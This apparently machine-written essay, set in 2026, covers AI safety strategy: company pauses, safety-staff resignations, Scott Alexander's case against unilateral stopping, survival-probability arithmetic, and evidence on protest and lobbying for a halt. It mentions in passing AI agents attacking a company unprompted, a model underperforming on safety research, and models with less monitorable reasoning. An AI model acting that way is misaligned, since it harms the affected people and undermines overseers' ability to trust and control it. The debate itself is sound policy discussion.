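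Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training in August. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. These decisions suggest that a company will sometimes accept a delay after an alarming finding, though none of them took a company out of the AI race.

Commercial pressure limits how long such delays can last. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez adds that a pause will set a company back further as AI does more of the research. A company that stops for a month today falls about a month behind, but a rival with fully automated research might make several months' progress in that time. Staff who could win a pause of a few weeks in 2026 may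 not be able to win one later, when it would matter more.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" has more than 1,300 signatories, which suggests that concern extends well beyond a handful of people. But they worked at several companies, and signing a letter takes much less effort than running a safety programme. The companies' leaders have used similar language. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The shared wording doesn't establish who influenced whom, and a company can let evaluators in and still proceed despite their objections.

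Zvi, writing after an AI conference that autumn, thinks the companies are terrified that progress is too fast for them to keep even current systems under control. He thinks they want to slow down so that they can keep control and then have AI do the alignment research, a plan he considers probably suicidal. Worried employees could therefore get the slowdown they asked for without getting what a pessimist thinks humanity needs.

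### Public resignations

Coxon had spent three years working on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He was not a safety researcher or especially senior, and he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that more than 125 million people viewed his post, though this may be the number of views rather than people. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

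He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the company would have to cut corners as the pressure increased. His resignation is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic's safety staff had done by then.

International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* includes a reply from a colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. He publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said that current models don't pose that threat and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to do so. Companies seldom want senior staff to say such things, so his statement deserves more weight than reassurance from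 him would.

Like Wiblin, Zvi credits Coxon, the Hugging Face attack and other events around that time with getting Washington's attention. He thinks they also alarmed lab employees and got the companies to speak up. Both men favour stronger action on AI, and neither can separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of the attack two months earlier.

Leike was much more senior than Coxon and had run the team responsible for the problem. When he resigned, he accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI thanked him and disbanded his team. Coxon's warning was more dramatic, but by 2026 people had also seen AI agents attack a company without being told to, and that probably explains much of the difference in what followed.

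Most people who leave say much less in public. Shlegeris has talked to many who thought their company wasn't cautious enough, and most never criticised it directly after leaving. They left mainly because they found it unpleasant to work there and expected to do better research elsewhere. A commenter on his essay counted around six people who had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another commenter, who had left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders untrustworthy, wrote that many of the policies safety people had pushed for, including some the commenter had pushed for, were valuable mostly as signals.

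Some people have become more influential by leaving. Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024, after losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly, and *AI 2027* reached its wide audience after he left. Whether more people should follow him depends partly on what they would achieve by staying.

### What would have happened without them

We can't answer that question from these cases, because we can't observe the same company without its safety staff. Karnofsky comes closest to an answer when he says Anthropic wouldn't have achieved its protections against weapons misuse without something like its policy. He saw the work from inside, but journalists, customers or governments might have demanded similar protections later. Some other companies have since adopted comparable protections. Anthropic's staff achieved more than Karnofsky claims if those companies copied Anthropic, but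 less if they were responding to the same outside pressures.

It's also hard to say who deserves the credit. Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, before he worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's policy might not have existed without METR, or been put into practice without the company's staff.

The Superalignment team is just as difficult to judge. OpenAI might have spent even less on the problem without the team. But the team's launch announcement may have reassured outsiders who would otherwise have pressed the company harder, and attracted researchers who could have done more elsewhere.

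The public record is also a poor sample of what safety staff do. Companies publicise their successes, and people who resign explain their frustrations. When an employee quietly talks a colleague out of a bad decision, neither has much reason to tell anyone. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario would do most of their work this way, so their achievements would be the hardest for an outsider to find. None of these cases directly tests his scenario, because Superalignment had a public mandate and a co-founder in charge, and Anthropic has far more than ten people who care about the problem.

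Comparing companies wouldn't settle how much safety staff achieve. Founders who worry about catastrophe hire more safety researchers, but they also make other careful decisions, so a company's better safety record might be due more to its founders than to its researchers. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could collect better evidence by recording what safety staff ask for and how often executives agree, but these records wouldn't show how much each agreed request reduces the danger from a system nobody has built yet.

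## Does pressing for a halt weaken the fallback inside the companies?

In the calculations so far, a campaigner could raise q, the chance of a halt, without changing n, the chance of surviving without one. Scott Alexander disputed this assumption for one kind of campaigning in *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026. If careful people leave the AI companies, or careful companies leave the race, humanity may be worse off when no treaty comes. His essay set off an argument that was still going on in December.

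Alexander doesn't object to campaigning in general. In *Open Thread 424* (March 2026), he told readers about a protest by StopTheRace.ai, which wanted each AI company to promise to stop its research if every other company did. He thought the request was reasonable, but so unlikely to be met that the protest would mostly raise awareness. Under such a promise, a careful company could continue its research if its rivals refused to stop. SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", would have the company stop anyway, and Alexander complains that its supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

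### The case against stopping alone

Zvi summarises Alexander's argument before answering it. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. A large part of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in futures without a pause, where a careful company may be able to use its lead well.
3. Those futures go better if the companies take alignment seriously. A pause depends more on public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance.
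4. Pressing careful companies to stop and careful employees to quit ruins the chance of carrying out the fallback.
5. It doesn't even help to bring about a pause, and probably makes one less likely.

Alexander concludes that pessimists should support a pause while preparing for the case where they don't get one, which he considers the traditional strategy.

In Vitalik's account of this fallback, Alexander's Plan C, the careful companies race ahead and widen their lead as much as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, unless only one of them is left in front. They then put all their effort into making one AI system safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies catch up.

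The plan needs staff who can recognise the critical point, persuade the executives to stop there, and do the alignment research in whatever time is left. A company that had lost those people might race just as fast and then fail to stop. This is the best reason to worry about resignations, and it applies even to people who dislike the company they work for.

Alexander grants that SURA makes sense under some combination of four assumptions. Alignment might be close to hopeless, at least in the conditions of Plan C, so abandoning the plan would lose little. Racing to superintelligence in these conditions might be wrong in itself. Racing might use up valuable time. And resignations might help raise awareness and win a pause. Zvi points out that the list isn't exhaustive, so SURA could be right even if all four were false.

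### Zvi's replies

Zvi agrees that a pause is unlikely and that much of the hope lies elsewhere, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it. But nobody can make everyone follow it, and he thinks the effect of a little more pressure is much harder to predict. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help a pause and, on balance, to help Plan C too.

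One reason is that most of the work helps both plans, though not equally. Employees who take alignment seriously can push their company to support a treaty and run safer experiments. A senator who has learned enough to want a treaty may also vote for inspections that make a race less reckless. Alexander is right in his third step that each plan has things it needs most, but that doesn't mean the plans conflict.

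Zvi also distinguishes what the world should do from what one person or group should do. The world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but it doesn't follow that every organisation must. A group that campaigns only for a halt could be making the most useful contribution it can, provided other people are working on the fallback.

Alexander believes that SURA has become the consensus among rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists. Zvi says this is false. He thinks even a weak version that leaves some room for a fallback is a minority position, and the full version is rare. No survey settles the matter, but the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" fit Zvi's description better, since they signed it while working at frontier companies. If few employees are likely to quit, somewhat more campaigning for them to do so won't empty the safety teams.

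The two men's disagreement about time is mainly over how much of it racing uses up. Zvi thinks racing obviously uses up some, and wants to discuss how much and what that time is worth. The amount can be roughly estimated from the leading company's lead. If a careful company is six months ahead and stops for good, the frontier stands still for about six months while the next company catches up, assuming that rivals don't hire its staff or get hold of its methods. So the world gains about as many months as Plan C would have spent on safety. Those months would give negotiators more time, but a less careful company would be in front when they ended. Under Plan C, the careful company would have the months to itself, along with a very powerful AI system to study.

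The value of that trade depends on whether the careful company would succeed. Alexander is fairly hopeful, partly because he thinks AI models pick up human virtues as they learn to imitate human writing. Zvi strongly disagrees. He says this would imply that a model is virtuous after its first stage of training until later training corrupts it, an idea he considers highly misleading at best. His *AI #194* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That is a bad sign for a plan that relies on AI to take over much of the alignment research, although a later model may do better.

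### What a resignation adds

Zvi writes in a section heading that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". His main example is Jacob Coxon, whose departure from Anthropic in September reached an enormous audience. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) writes that for years such warnings had failed to spread beyond the community of people making them. In his account, the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI mathematical breakthrough had made a wider audience receptive by September, and Coxon's warning spread in a way Coxon had not foreseen.

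If Lambert is right, Coxon's resignation worked largely because of when it happened. Earlier resignations over safety had gone mostly unnoticed outside the field, and the tenth after Coxon's might too. His example shows that a resignation can raise the alarm, but someone deciding whether to quit can't assume theirs will.

Coxon's resignation also weakened the fallback very little, because he wasn't a safety researcher and no alignment project depended on him. A senior alignment researcher who resigned would be harder to replace, but might also attract more attention. Alexander's argument is much stronger against that kind of resignation than against Coxon's, yet SURA, as he defines it, covers both.

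People can also warn the public without leaving their companies. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said publicly that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a post responding to him by Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona. She asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated them, and called for a pause and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Wang had asked the industry to leave its "default path" and rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, but he hadn't asked for a ban. One politician's post is weak evidence about legislation, but it suggests that a warning from someone still working at an AI company can support the case for a halt.

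An alarmed public might demand something foolish, but Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers, doesn't think getting the public involved is very dangerous. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she disagrees with some people around her who she says treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake.

In her essay of 10 November, she also argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping too much. She considers the harm from over-regulation minuscule by comparison, and thinks badly designed rules would very often just slow things down by accident. She also sees little risk that a stopped industry would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

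These points answer people who fear a halt, and Alexander mostly isn't one of them. His complaint is about what happens if the campaign fails, and one company stopping alone would not stop dangerous AI. Grace's argument does weaken his case in one respect, because if too much regulation would do very little harm, campaigners needn't wait to address the public until they have worked out the ideal treaty. A blunt message about the danger may be good enough, though they could deliver it without asking anyone to resign.

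### Staying and speaking out

A proposal from the year before, *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Buteau and Bagiński, 2025), would separate the two halves of SURA. Buteau and Bagiński address people who joined AI companies to make them safer, think the race is unacceptably likely to end in disaster, and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. They want these people to say publicly that a saner world would coordinate not to build such dangerous systems, at least until somebody knew how to build them safely. Employees could leave out the word "insane" to preserve their influence at work. They could also present themselves as people who will cooperate if enough others do and will otherwise try to win.

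This keeps the alignment researchers where Alexander wants them and removes a common reason for ignoring their warnings. Legislators can reasonably wonder how dangerous a technology is if the experts on its dangers seem content to help build it, and a researcher who says "I would rather you stopped all of us" answers that doubt.

But a company that lets its researchers give interviews expects them to be careful, and may withdraw permission from someone who keeps calling for the industry to shut down. Its executives may also start to see the whole safety team as troublemakers, and listen to it less when a dangerous model is ready for release. Researchers could make the same case on internal message boards with less risk, and perhaps change more of their colleagues' minds, but legislators wouldn't hear them.

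Evan Hubinger's frank public reply to Coxon suggests that Anthropic, at least, tolerates a lot of candor from its employees. Backing a ban would go a step further. If a company punished someone for doing so, its other employees would learn something useful about how much influence they had.

Alexander's follow-up in November, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, suggests giving more power to the people who stay. American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. A company can't fire them for organising, or for striking over those conditions. Alexander thinks many safety demands would qualify, including whistleblower protection and enough staff for safety teams. He thinks fear of self-improving AI would also qualify, because such AI would take over the researchers' own jobs. Employees making other demands would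 lose this protection, but he expects companies would hesitate to fire people worth tens of millions of dollars each.

He also thinks unions could offer a way around competition law. The law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down, but agreements between unions get less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. The researchers could call their counterparts at Anthropic and ask whether they would strike if their own company tried to build one. If both groups refused, neither company would fall behind the other.

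This would be a mutual stop on a small scale, which suits Alexander's preference for bargains over unilateral sacrifice. But employees at a less careful company might not join, and the plan depends on researchers being almost impossible to replace. A strike would hurt the companies less as AI becomes able to do more of the research, so an organised workforce would have the most power in the next year or two, and might lose it just when Plan C needs somebody to insist on a pause.

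### How much damage would cancel the gain

The survival formula can include Alexander's worry. Suppose a campaign raises q by a and lowers n by d. The overall chance of survival then changes by

a·(h − n) − (1 − q − a)·d

The first part is the benefit of making a halt more likely. The second is the damage to the fallback, which matters only if no halt happens despite the campaign.

In the earlier illustration, q is 5%, h (the chance of survival with a halt) is 60% and n is 10%. A campaign that lifts q to 6% adds 0.5 points to the chance of survival. Since there is still no halt in 94% of futures, the campaign breaks even if it lowers n by 0.53 points (0.5 ÷ 0.94). It is therefore worth running if n falls to 9.6%, but does more harm than good if n falls to 9.3%.

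The table repeats this calculation for other estimates, each time with a campaign that adds one point to q. The rows for Kokotajlo and Greenblatt use an invented starting point, in which a careful company leads and spends its lead on safety in half of the futures without a halt, and the other half are an all-out race. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 30% in the first case and 10% in the second, so his n is the average, 20%. Greenblatt puts it at 80% and 55%, so his n is 67.5%. Both rows use the same q and h as before. The last row uses Alexander's older estimates.

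| Estimates | q | h | n | Gain if n doesn't change | Fall in n that cancels the gain | As a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5% | 60% | 10% | 0.50 points | 0.53 points | 5% |
| Illustration, gloomier | 5% | 60% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 75% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Greenblatt | 10% | 75% | 67.5% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| Alexander, older | 40% | 88% | 78% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.2% |

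Someone who thinks n is 1% can campaign almost without worrying about the companies, because the campaign would do net harm only if it destroyed nearly two-thirds of the fallback. On Alexander's figures, losing about one part in 460 of the fallback would be enough. It makes sense that he is nervous about SURA, since he is hopeful about Plan C, and that people who expect Plan C to fail are indifferent. They can disagree completely about whether to campaign even if they agree on how a campaign would affect the companies.

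Zvi's distinction between a little SURA and a lot of it also shows up in the numbers. On Kokotajlo's estimates, a campaign that adds one percentage point to q does more good than harm if it turns fewer than about three in every hundred no-halt futures from a careful company's lead into an all-out race. On Greenblatt's, the limit is about one in three hundred. If every careful company stopped, and all the no-halt futures became races, q would have to rise from 10% to about 24% on Kokotajlo's estimates, and to about 66% on Greenblatt's, to make up for it. Half the industry giving up a fortune might well frighten governments enough to raise q that much, but it is not a safe assumption.

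All of this assumes that the campaign does some damage, but it may help instead. Wiblin thinks that holding AI companies to account, partly through employees who object or quit, has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort people have put in. If the threat of resignations makes a company more careful, n rises along with q and there is no trade-off. The threat probably works best while only a few people carry it out, since a company has no reason to please its safety staff once they have all left.

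The fallback can also make a halt less likely. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has quietly circulated a draft federal law that would limit the government's power to stop a company from training a model. Under the draft, the commerce secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk, and a stop order would expire after 45 days. He says the draft would also take away US states' power to halt a dangerous model. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but campaigners would first have to win enough votes there.

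So people who strengthen a careful company may also be strengthening an opponent of the halt they want. In the original illustration, work that raised n from 10% to 11% would do net harm if it also lowered q from 5% to below about 3.1%. One researcher's decision to join Anthropic surely has a tiny effect on both figures. Whether it does net harm depends on the ratio between the two effects, which nobody has measured.

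### The facts and the moral question

Much of the disagreement is about whether the careful companies would actually stop at the critical point. If they wouldn't, their lead is worth little and resignations do little to weaken the fallback. In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander concedes that these companies might fail to arrange a pause among themselves. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that executives can stop, but they lasted weeks, came after alarming discoveries, and didn't require any company to trust another. Plan C requires a longer pause under far more pressure.

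It also matters who replaces the people who leave. If a company replaces an alignment researcher with someone equally worried, it loses a few months of work. If it can find only people who don't care, or gives the position to the team that builds more powerful models, it loses much more.

The answers may be needed soon. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI research speeding up explosively in 2027, though he thinks many people have moved their forecasts too far and should also prepare for a fairly normal 2029. A very short timetable partly supports Alexander, because a resignation today would have little time to help bring about a treaty, and a company would have to get through the critical period with roughly its current staff. But it also leaves less time for alignment research, which makes the fallback less worth protecting.

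These facts wouldn't satisfy Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US. On Shapira's podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She called Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the six-premise estimate of AI risk, a sellout for joining the company. In her view, even carefully worked-out reasons for joining don't excuse it.

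Alexander resists this partly by comparing work at a frontier company with using its products, since customers also help to pay for the race. Zvi, who shares some of Elmore's moral judgment but is less absolute, is appalled by the comparison, because a subscriber adds a trivial sum to a company's revenue while a leading researcher may bring a dangerous system months closer. That is a fair answer about people who build more powerful models, but it applies less clearly to alignment researchers, whose work may also make the company's products easier to sell.

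People on both sides sometimes confuse the moral question of whether to leave an AI company with that of whether to persuade others to leave. Someone who believes it is wrong to help build superintelligence has a reason to leave, whatever that does to n. But if Alexander is right about the consequences, persuading others to leave could make everyone less safe, and a rule against building dangerous AI doesn't require it. A researcher could therefore quit on principle, explain why in public, and still hope that the colleague who runs the safety tests stays.

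## Protest and lobbying as ways to win a halt

People who want a halt mostly protest or lobby for one. Protesters hope to change public opinion, or to show politicians how strongly people already feel, until politicians see doing nothing as riskier than acting. Max Blair, an organiser with the San Francisco group Stop the AI Race, says in KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) that some politicians and company chiefs have begun pushing for limits, but that getting those limits will take "a groundswell of public support".

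Lobbyists appeal directly to decision-makers. ControlAI (2026) describes its method as repeatedly meeting everyone who matters in the democratic process, explaining the risk of extinction, and asking them to act. It thinks countries will make the real sacrifices a halt requires only if their leaders understand the danger. It hopes enough countries will take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war and use similar tools against it, such as inspections and sanctions.

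Protest and lobbying both aim to raise q, the chance of a halt, but campaigners can't observe it directly. They can count marchers and signatures, but these are weak evidence that the United States and China are any closer to an agreement.

### Evidence from rainy days

Big protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so a later change in how those places vote is weak evidence that the protests had an effect. To get around this, some researchers compare two places that were equally likely to have rain on the day of a protest, when only one did. Rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so a later difference between the two places may well be due to the protest.

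*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to estimate the effects of rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Where it was dry that day, the local movement grew stronger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress with large protests in their districts also voted more conservatively afterwards. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, which suggests that the rallies influenced people who hadn't attended.

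Protest can also backfire. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6–2.5% towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Using rainfall as an instrumental variable, he estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved white voters 1.5–7.9% towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

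A known weakness of the method is that rain affects many things besides turnout. Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* lists 194 ways the weather could produce a difference that looks like an effect of something else. One wet afternoon probably doesn't change most of these other things much, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

A bigger problem for AI campaigners is that researchers tend to study famous movements. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) looked at 14 movements from 2017 to 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. The protests set off a lot of online activity but mostly had no measurable effect on opinions or votes. The one exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd. A campaigner should therefore expect an ordinary march to change very little, though it has a small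 chance of being part of a wave of protests that changes a lot.

### Moderates and radicals

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments about the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate faction more if they had also read about one that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Reading about a faction with radical demands did not have this effect.

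*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the movement that used them, because people found it harder to identify with the protesters.

These results give little support to the idea that an extreme demand makes a milder one look reasonable. A legal march calling for everyone to stop building frontier AI has a radical agenda but ordinary tactics, so it probably wouldn't make ControlAI's demands look more reasonable, though it might help ControlAI in other ways.

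In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report experiments in which they showed 10,800 people various headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias. Present harms still worried them much more. The experiments did not test protests, and people who report more worry right after reading a headline may have forgotten it by the next election.

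### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can test lobbying more directly than protest, by choosing at random which legislators to lobby. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) found that Michigan legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill if constituents phoned them about it. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, however, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no effect from lobbying in four field experiments in two state legislatures.

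An anti-bullying bill has few opponents and costs very little. A halt would cost some of the world's richest companies much of their expected profit, so a campaigner should expect a round of phone calls about it to gain less than 12 points.

### The AI marches

PauseAI began in 2023, and its early protests were tiny; one in London in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people. The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions on how companies develop AI. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, expected the march to look tiny compared with what would come next.

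Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on 21 March, from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of protesters, while the Stop The AI Race event page lists 189 people as having gone. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

The table gives the main marches of 2026. Where reports of the turnout differ, it gives both.

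| Date | City | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | About 300 at the peak | Company chiefs publicly support a pause |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Dozens, or nearly 200 | Each company pledges to pause if the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Over 200, or about 400 | The same pledge, with China included |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen, or "dozens" | A pause, a treaty and a local AI emergency |
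| 14 November | San Francisco | About 150 | A US–China treaty against superintelligence |
| 21 November | London | Hundreds | Tighter regulation |

The higher July figure comes from Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) and the lower one from Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Torrez (2026) put the September crowd at about two dozen, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) gives the vaguer figure. In October activists rallied outside OpenAI again as part of a nationwide protest (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026). The November rally there was one of about 20 that the group had announced around the world, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that PauseAI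 UK marched on Downing Street a week later.

The London protests grew a great deal from 2025 to 2026, but those in San Francisco didn't grow steadily during 2026. The September march took place less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had reached an enormous audience. The march was held on a weekday morning at short notice, which partly explains the low turnout, but very few of the people who saw his warning joined a march. The Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, while July's march drew 400. Even if each of those 400 marchers produced ten extra votes, the total would be 4,000, in a city whose results were not going to affect who controls Congress.

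These marches may be more useful for recruiting than for persuading. Aleesa Carbo, a student who took part in July, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that demonstrations might not be enough on their own but could get people to contact their representatives. Bergan and Cole's experiment suggests that such contact can influence how legislators vote.

### Pausing if everyone else does

In the pledge that Stop the AI Race wanted in March and July, each chief executive would publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". This differs from the unilateral stop that Scott Alexander argues against, because a company that signed would not have to pause until all the others had signed. That makes refusal awkward for anyone who says that only competition keeps them racing.

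Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would be open to such a pause. *Open Thread 424* explains that the protesters who marched in March did not target his company for this reason. Anthropic had expressed interest in a pause, but its new scaling policy did not commit to one. By July, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had directly answered the protesters, whose route now also included Google DeepMind.

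If a pledge takes effect only when every company signs, any one company can block it. As an invented example, if seven companies had to sign, including some in China, and each independently had a 70% chance of doing so, the chance of a pause would be about 8%. In practice, one signature might well make the next more likely. The word "credibly" also leaves open how to check that a rival in another country has really stopped training, which is the hardest part. But a partial list of signatories could still be useful. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, a senator who wanted to regulate them could quote their pledge.

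In September Trazzi's group changed its target and marched to San Francisco's City Hall to demand a local pause. He explains in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had just asked for government intervention to slow the race, and that the US government hadn't answered. The protesters also called on OpenAI and Anthropic staff to quit, which is closer to what Alexander objects to. In November, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the protesters asked for a treaty, but Trump ruled one out for now in his speech there.

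### The attack on Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence. Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, reportedly with no connection to the 20-year-old.

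People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but many others celebrated it on social media. Transformer suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad movement that could turn their fear and anger into political action. That is plausible, though one person's alleged crime can't show whether a larger movement would have prevented it.

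The harm to the campaign is hard to estimate, because nobody can count the people who would otherwise have joined or the officials who became less willing to meet a campaigner. But the campaign didn't collapse. The July march was larger than the one in March, and British politicians kept signing ControlAI's statement that spring.

Peaceful groups have good reason not to count on violence by a radical fringe making them look better, even though Simpson and colleagues' results suggest it might. Their participants read about two clearly separate factions, whereas the suspect had used PauseAI's own forum, so opponents can easily present him as a member. Wasow's findings about 1968 also suggest that violence makes voters care more about order than about the protesters' cause, although the 1968 riots were large and the suspect apparently acted alone.

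### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI started approaching British politicians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes doing much of the early work herself, usually with one colleague in the room. The most detailed assessment of the results, which lgonza co-wrote, covers the period to 5 May 2026. Its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest. By 5 May 2026, with about three staff doing the work, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 from the UK Parliament and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

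About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so perhaps a third of the signatories signed without a meeting, unless many meetings included several politicians.

Signing the statement doesn't commit a politician to supporting a halt. The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician could agree with all of this and still want British companies to build very powerful AI under a good regulator.

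Some signatories have gone much further. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and in March a cross-party group of MPs proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the UK and have the government seek a global ban. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

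More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. It also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law, especially without government support.

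The lobbyists had reached many politicians, but few who could make the decision. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Backbench MPs are easier to meet and can embarrass a government, but they usually can't make it pass a law.

ControlAI now works in other countries too. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, it claims to have given more than 400 briefings to lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany, and to have more than 30 Canadian supporters. Its US staff, equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees, briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. The US work is the most likely to affect q, because a halt would require the United States but not Britain.

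ControlAI also advised on the Sanders–Casar bill in Congress, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that it was still in committee after the midterms. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters, so at least two people have publicly backed a ban without leaving their companies.

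### Speaking bluntly

MIRI decided against asking for a little less than it wants and trading favours to get it, as many lobbyists do. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that politicians will pass laws strong enough for a halt only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It expects the usual bargaining to reduce most proposals to ineffective compromises.

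MIRI gives two other reasons for speaking openly. Many groups already take the diplomatic approach, and their staff often agree with MIRI in private, which leaves room for someone to say so in public. Audiences are also numb to ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them. MIRI accepts that some people may stop inviting it to meetings. It chose not to invest in protests or grassroots organising because it didn't think they suited its strengths, though some of its staff march in their own time.

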